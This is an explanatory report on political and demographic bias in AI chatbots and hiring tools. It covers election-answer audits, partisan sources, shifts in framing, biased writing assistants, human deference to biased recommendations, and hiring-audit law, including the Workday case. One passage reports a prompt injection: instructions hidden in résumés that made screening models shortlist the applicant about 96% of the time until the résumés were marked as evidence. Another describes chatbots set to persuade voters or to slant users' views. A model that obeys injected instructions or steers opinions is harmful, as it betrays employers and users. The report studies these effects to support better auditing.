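In the EBU and BBC study, assistants gave different answers in Canada and Belgium when asked whether Trump was starting a trade war. ChatGPT answered in Canada that he was mainly targeting Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity named the European Union in Belgium. This was not a paired test, because the assistant, the language of the question and the broadcaster whose sources were requested all differed, and any of these differences could explain the answers.

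### A clear gap between English and Spanish

The ISD audit comes closest to a paired test because it asked the same models the same questions in English and Spanish. For each state, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions about voting and five that contained a misleading claim. They checked answers to the ordinary questions against official sources and counted an answer as complete only if a voter could safely act on it.

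The six models answered 150 ordinary questions in each language, and 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. This 16-point gap is unlikely to be chance, because its standard error would be only about 5.5 percentage points even if the six models' answers to each question counted as one.

Every model did worse in Spanish than in English. GPT-5.5 had the smallest drop, 7 points to 82%, and Meta's Muse Spark had the largest, 23 points to 38%. About 64% of the overall decline came from incomplete or unclear answers rather than false ones. On the simple question of whether people could vote by mail, only 42% of Spanish answers were complete, 35 points lower than in English. Some answers confused polling places with county election offices because the models translated a term too literally.

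IFPG also found that chatbots gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A newspaper that tests its reader chatbot only in English could therefore serve its Spanish-speaking readers worse without knowing it.

Both audits are limited evidence about the products people use. ISD asked each question once and tested five of its six models through a programming interface. In the IFPG test, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to a third of voting questions, and ChatGPT to a tenth. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results through the website.

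### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

NewsGuard's analysts wrote prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. ChatGPT cited at least one partisan site in 70.8% of its answers, Claude in 50% and Grok in 29.2%. Only one of the 168 answers identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

In NewsGuard's test, left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The gap may reflect publishing volume rather than a preference for the left, since NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more often during the test. If they had published three times as many relevant articles, a search tool that picked articles at random would cite them about three times as often, close to the ratio NewsGuard found. To test for a preference, an auditor would have to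 give the model equal numbers of comparable articles from each side.

ISD, by contrast, found that no model tended to cite partisan sources and that 60% of citations for ordinary questions went to government sites. The two findings are compatible because ISD asked about voting rules, which official pages explain, while NewsGuard's prompts involved sites it already knew to be partisan. NewsGuard's figure of 48.2% is therefore a poor estimate for election answers in general. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

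Other journalists have found the same weakness. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes how ChatGPT recommended a Michigan Democrat's affordability plan and linked to the "Kalamazoo Beacon". That site had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. It belonged to a network of 37 sites that mostly promoted Democrats, and NPR could not find out who ran them.

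The sources that chatbots cite can also lean right. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes Washington Post tests in which chatbots cited a voter guide that one man had built with AI. Copilot cited it in 75% of its election answers and ChatGPT in 22%. Claude at first used established nonprofit guides, but frequently linked to the new one in the second round of tests. Which way the sources lean can therefore depend on who has published most recently, and a test can go out of date within weeks.

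Conventional search engines have similar problems. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes how NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots failed less often, and NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that AI answers and search results cited state-aligned media at mostly similar rates. A reporter who switches from chatbots back to ordinary search would still have to check who runs each site.

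### How summaries change the framing

In the EBU and BBC study, 6% of answers had a significant problem with presenting opinion as fact. One Copilot answer presented as fact a Czech politician's view, taken from an interview, that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". Another presented the White House's explanation of how Trump had calculated tariffs as undisputed. Both answers left out who was speaking, which would have been the reader's main clue that others might disagree.

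The journalists also checked the answers for value judgements that were not in the cited report. They found 141 significant cases among 2,221 answers that used or claimed to use their organisations' work, again about 6%. Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT" believed Viktor Orbán had undermined democracy, although the Swedish broadcaster had only reported other people's criticism.

These figures are good evidence that AI summaries can change the framing of news, but they are less useful for estimating how often a newsroom's own tool does so. The questions included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's work, which may have encouraged Gemini to invent attributions. A newsroom tool is usually given one article and doesn't have to search for it. The broadcasters also graded the use of their own journalism and were campaigning for more control over it, so they may have been strict.

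### Slanted drafts can change the writer's mind

Experiments on writing assistants suggest that a slanted draft can influence the person who is supposed to correct it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favored social media, some had one whose suggestions opposed it, and the rest had no assistant. The slanted suggestions shifted both the opinions people expressed in their posts and the views they reported in a survey afterwards toward the assistant's position.

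Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later ran two experiments with 2,582 participants, described in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Most participants did not notice that the AI's suggestions were slanted. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its effect on their attitudes. Suggestions shown during writing also influenced participants more than reading similar arguments did.

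The participants were not professional journalists, who may be better at resisting suggestion. The researchers had also set the assistants to argue for one side, so an ordinary model's milder slant would probably have a smaller effect. The same caution applies to a *Nature* study covered in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, which found that chatbots could meaningfully sway voters, because those chatbots were also instructed to persuade.

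### What an editor gains from detecting a bias

An editor can correct or disclose a bias that is known and stable. Suppose a newspaper uses a model to summarise parliamentary debates. The government and opposition speak for equal time, but the summaries give the government 58% of the space. Every quotation is accurate, so fact-checkers find no errors. Once the editor knows about the 8-point shift, staff can restore the missing arguments, or change the tool's instructions and measure the split again.

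The newspaper can find such a shift by comparing each summary with its transcript. If the difference varies between debates with a standard deviation of 20 points, the formula for paired tests gives the number of debates needed for an 80% chance of detecting it:

**n = (2.80 × 20 / 8)² = 49.**

Detecting a shift of 2 points would take 784 debates. A newsroom can therefore test its own tool for a large slant with reasonable effort, but it may never process enough similar stories to detect a small one.

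The consistency of a bias matters as much as its size. The 8-point average might combine a 20-point shift towards the government on tax with a 4-point shift towards the opposition on defence. Subtracting 8 points from every result would then leave the tax summaries 12 points too favourable to the government and make the defence summaries 12 points too favourable to the opposition. The editor needs separate results for the main subjects, and new tests whenever the supplier changes the model or the search tool.

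Ordinary fact-checking is unlikely to reveal a bias nobody knows about, because fact-checkers verify claims one at a time and do not usually ask which true claims are missing. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement, sometimes lending credibility to conspiracy theories. Journalists in the EBU and BBC study rated context separately from accuracy and found that 14% of answers had a significant problem with context.

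### Do the usual safeguards work?

Checking sources works well against disguised partisan sites if someone opens the link and looks into the publisher. A reporter who saw that all 16 stories in the Kalamazoo Beacon promoted one candidate would have good reason to distrust it. Readers are less likely to notice, since only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

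The number and appearance of citations are poor guides to accuracy. In the ISD audit, GPT-5.5 cited the fewest sources and Gemini the most, yet they were the two most accurate models. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried factual errors. A lack of any citations is a better warning sign, since only a third of the answers without them in the ISD audit were complete.

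**Asking several models** helps when their weaknesses differ. On Ohio's voting rules, accuracy ranged from 30% to 83% between models, so a second answer could expose many mistakes. But models often make the same mistake. On one Pennsylvania question, all six gave an outdated answer in at least one language, because they missed a 2025 court ruling on undated postal ballots. At the audit's average error rates of 12% in English and 18% in Spanish, the chance of this happening if all the errors were independent would be

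**(1 − 0.88 × 0.82)⁶ ≈ 0.0005,**

or about one question in 2,000. The test contained only 150. Agreement between models may therefore mean only that they found the same old web pages. It is equally weak protection against a political slant that most models share.

Models are more reliable fact-checkers for familiar claims than for new ones. The six models in the ISD audit rejected 91% of the misleading claims in English and endorsed about 1%. They did best on well-known allegations of election fraud that journalists had already investigated. But five of them failed, in either language, to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

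Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it published corrections. During the midterm campaign, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated accusations from a Russia-linked fake video about a Senate candidate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Reporters need the most help with new claims like this one, which other journalists have had little time to check.

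**Human editing** can catch many problems when editors have the original material and clear criteria, as the journalists in the EBU and BBC study did. The writing experiments suggest that editing works less well when the editor starts from the model's draft. A reporter could reduce this risk by choosing the angle, the essential facts and the people to quote before seeing any AI text. An editor could then check the draft against that list as well as sentence by sentence.

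AI labels do little to help readers detect slant. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required publishers to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public. Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) explains that the rule does not ban newsrooms from using AI. The law exempts text that a person has reviewed if someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so an edited article may carry no label. When there is a label, readers learn from it that a model wrote the text, but not which sources the model favoured or what it left out.

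## How do these biases affect decisions about people, and do required audits catch them?

People who review an AI's recommendations tend to follow them, even biased ones. The standard measure in required hiring audits is also too coarse to catch most of the gaps that researchers find in current models. A hiring tool can therefore pass its audit and still disadvantage thousands of applicants, even if a person approves every decision.

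### Do human reviewers correct a biased recommendation?

Many employers leave the final choice to a person. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. To test whether human review removes bias, they had 528 people in the United States choose candidates for 16 jobs, eight high-paying and eight low-paying.

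For each job, participants saw five résumés from men and had four minutes to pick three. Four of the candidates were equally qualified; two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. Everyone first chose without AI, then with AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The researchers based the moderate level on how three real language models ranked similar résumés. The table shows how often the AI, and then the participants, favoured the White candidates.

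| Recommendations | AI, high-paid jobs | People, high-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | People, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| No White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

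Participants followed moderate bias almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. They showed clear resistance only when the recommendations were completely one-sided, and even then in 9% to 15% of cases.

Distrust of the AI offered limited protection. People who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only about 4 percentage points when extreme bias matched the stereotype that White people hold high-status jobs, but by 49 points when the bias contradicted it. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand seemed to raise the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

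The experiment probably overstates how readily a professional recruiter would defer. The participants came from an online panel, and the qualified candidates were equally good, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one. Wilson and colleagues also note that earlier studies had mixed results on whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias. But recruiters often choose between similar candidates in a hurry, and small biases are harder to notice than the ones in this experiment. With a gap of 2 percentage points, a disadvantaged group receives one fewer favourable decision in every 50 applications because of the tool's bias, and a reviewer who sees one application at a time has almost no chance of spotting that.

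### What happens when many employers use similar models

If a million members of a group apply, a gap of 2 percentage points means 20,000 fewer favourable decisions for that group. Each employer may see too few applications to notice the gap, but the company that supplies the tool could find it easily.

Human employers differ in their prejudices, so an applicant whom one company treats unfairly may do better at the next. If every company uses the same model, that applicant may be rejected everywhere. To measure how far different models make the same choices, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, gave ten open models 760 pairs of candidates from 76 occupations and varied the name and graduation year of one candidate in each pair. They counted that candidate as systematically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half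 the time.

If each model had an independent, even chance of preferring the rival, this would happen to

**(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 11 / 1,024 ≈ 1.1% of candidates.**

The models' exclusion rate rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. Most of the increase came from closer agreement about qualifications, which is partly what an employer wants. Bias mainly affected who was excluded. The rate was 20.1% for candidates whose graduation year suggested an age of 45 to 58, and 14.5% for those who seemed to be 22 to 35.

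The age gap is notable because most of the audits described earlier tested only race and gender. After post-training, all ten models chose older candidates less often, by 1.2 to 12.7 points. Some of this gap may not be a reaction to age itself, since an earlier graduation date on an otherwise unchanged profile may make a career look slow. The exclusion rates also come from the same two candidates facing each other ten times, whereas a real applicant meets different rivals at each company. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models agree with each other than it is of how many people can't find work as a result.

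### Biases that a model develops on the job

A model that has access to the results of its earlier decisions can develop a bias against a group it has never encountered. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models act as hiring consultants in an imaginary city. In each of 40 rounds, a model filled one job by choosing among members of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and was then told whether the person it chose had succeeded. Every candidate had the same 90% chance of success in every job.

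A language model can form a stereotype from one unlucky result. *AI Doesn't Just Inherit Hiring Bias, It Invents New Ones* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a case in which an Aima candidate failed as a doctor by chance, and the model then steered other Aima applicants away from medicine and towards lower-status work.

Wu and colleagues measured how strongly each group ended up in particular kinds of work. They sorted the jobs into four types, such as caring professions that need high skill, and calculated for each group

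**stratification = 2 + Σ p log₂ p,**

where p is the share of the group's hires that went to each type. The score is 0 if a group's hires are spread evenly over the four types, 1 if they are split evenly between two, and 2 if all of them are in one. Random hiring scored 0.25 on average, because small numbers rarely divide evenly. People who played the same game scored 0.84, and the leading models averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models generally scored higher than their predecessors.

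A paired test would miss this bias because it sends each application as a separate request, so the model has no earlier results to learn from. The group that suffers also tends to change between runs, so an average over many runs could show no gap. An auditor would have to run whole sequences of decisions, with feedback, and examine each sequence separately. When Claude Sonnet 4 answered without reasoning, its pattern varied less between runs, so a preference for certain names or list positions may have contributed to its score of 1.79.

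The game made stereotyping easy. Nine in ten hires succeeded, so a model lost nothing by repeating an early choice, and it was told only the candidates' group. When the researchers cut the success rate to 10%, most models spread the groups more evenly. In a similar task about settling refugees, giving the models each person's age and education also reduced sorting by group. A tool that reads full résumés and gets no feedback on who succeeded should be much less prone to this kind of stereotyping.

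Telling the models to be fair helped only somewhat. The most effective remedy was a bonus for variety, which shrank each time the model hired from the same group for the same type of job. With it, almost every model except Gemini scored below random hiring. But if groups differ in qualifications, the bonus can lower the number of successful hires. An employer who rewarded a tool for choosing by race could also be breaking discrimination law.

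### Equal treatment does not make a good screener

An audit of group differences does not measure validity, which is whether a screener picks people who can do the job. For example, an employer that tossed a coin for each applicant would treat every group alike but choose badly.

Roy and colleagues tested four models for both properties, using 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job. They found little or no bias when they changed names to suggest a different race, ethnicity or Indian caste. The models were less reliable at recognising qualifications, especially in pass-or-fail decisions. As described earlier, one model kept shortlisting an engineer after the researchers removed three required qualifications from the résumé.

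Applicants could also manipulate the result. Some résumés contained an instruction to shortlist the candidate, and without protection the models followed it about 96% of the time. Marking the résumé as evidence rather than instructions, and setting clear rules on who may grant exceptions, cut this to below 6%. If applicants from every group used the trick equally often, an audit for racial or gender bias would not detect it.

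A model that relies more on candidates' qualifications is not necessarily less biased. In the experiment by Bone and colleagues, qualifications explained 9.3% of the variation in the models' choices before post-training and 16.5% after, but the models also became 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose older candidates. An employer therefore needs to test both whether changing a relevant qualification changes the result and whether changing an irrelevant detail leaves it the same.

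### How large a gap can pass an audit?

Required hiring audits usually rely on the impact ratio:

**impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most successful group.**

US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, between two groups' selection rates as a sign that a selection method may be discriminatory. If a tool calls back 56% of the applicants in one group, it fails this test only if it calls back less than 0.80 × 56% = 44.8% of the other group, a gap of more than 11.2 percentage points. With a million applicants in each group, the tool could pass while giving the second group 112,000 fewer callbacks.

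A gap fails only when it exceeds a fifth of the higher rate, so the result depends heavily on how selective the employer is.

| Case | Higher rate | Lower rate | Impact ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 2 points | 56% | 54% | 0.96 | Passes |
| Gap of 3 points | 56% | 53% | 0.95 | Passes |
| Gap of 2 points, selective employer | 8% | 6% | 0.75 | Fails |
| Human employers, Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.65% | 6.45% | 0.67 | Fails |
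| Human employers, Kline and colleagues | about 25% | about 23% | 0.92 | Passes |

The last row shows that the racial discrimination found in a careful experiment with 84,000 applications would have passed the 0.80 threshold. A gap of 2 points fails only if the higher rate is below 10%, and a gap of 3 points only if it is below 15%. The guidelines allow smaller differences to count as evidence if they are statistically and practically significant, so an employer with a ratio above 0.80 can still face a claim.

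Small samples also make the ratio unreliable. With 100 applicants in each group and selection rates of 56% and 54%, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.75 to 1.24, so the data would fit either a clear failure or a bias in the opposite direction. Knowledge at Wharton reports that researchers who tried the measure on language models found some disparities but could not draw strong conclusions, so they turned to paired tests.

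The more basic limitation is that the ratio compares real groups of applicants, whose qualifications may differ. Suppose an unbiased tool would select 60% of one group and 56% of another because the first group has more experience. If a bias lowers the first group's rate by 4 percentage points, both rates become 56% and the ratio is 1. A paired name test would find this bias. The ratio is still useful because it can reveal unequal results that come from a job requirement or a postcode, which a name test would miss.

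### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires automated hiring tools to undergo an independent bias audit every year. The audit must report impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.60, keep using the tool and still comply with it, although the figure might help an applicant sue under other laws. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability, so it could miss the age gap that Bone and colleagues found. The law applies only if the tool replaces or substantially assists a person's judgement. An employer can therefore conclude that no audit is necessary because recruiters make the real decisions, even though the recruiters may simply follow the tool.

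Violations can cost employers up to $1,500 a day, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, but penalties deter employers only if the city looks for violations. In an audit published in December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases of non-compliance among 32 companies that the city had already reviewed. The city had found one. These cases concerned whether employers had followed the procedure, not whether their tools were biased.

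### The EU and US states

The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high risk. Gao and colleagues note that these systems therefore need a conformity assessment and ongoing monitoring. The company that develops a hiring tool can carry out the assessment itself. It has to examine its data for possible biases, but the Act does not set a maximum acceptable gap. The Act also requires human oversight and warns that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output. The experiment with biased recommendations supports this warning.

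These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so applicants and employers need to check the current start date before relying on them.

US state laws mostly make employers responsible for discriminatory results without prescribing a particular test. Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, and Mills describes it as the strictest such provision in any state. Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to tell people when they use it. Under California regulations in force since October 2025, evidence that an employer tested for bias, or failed to, can count in a discrimination case. This gives employers a reason to run better tests than the law requires.

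### The Workday case

A major US lawsuit over AI hiring concerns Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, and the plaintiffs now allege that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday denies this and says that its tools assess only job qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

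On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the disputed claims against Workday to proceed. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that California's discrimination law can apply even to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Workday can be directly liable for its own part in the screening, even if the employers are not liable. If that reasoning holds, a supplier can't avoid responsibility by blaming the employers that use its software.

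The judge also let one plaintiff argue that the software used signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, to screen people out. This matters for testing because a tool can ignore a stated disability and still penalise applicants for its effects on their work history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. None of these rulings decided whether the tools are biased.

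Bias may be difficult to prove even in court. In May 2026, a judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge accepted that lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice, and that Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs also failed to get applicants' records through Workday, because the records belong to its customers. Workday did have to produce government reports on its own workforce, since it hires with the same tools it sells. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend having lawyers direct bias tests so that the results stay confidential. A company that does this can tell the public that it tests for bias without revealing the results.

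The next dispute is over who can sue together. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs want to represent much larger groups in their other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes filings of 10 November in which Workday argues that the three disputed features work differently, that each customer configures them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. These objections are serious because a gap in one employer's settings may not exist in another's. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the people in the age claim would have to sue individually, and a rejected applicant can rarely detect a gap of a few points from a single decision.
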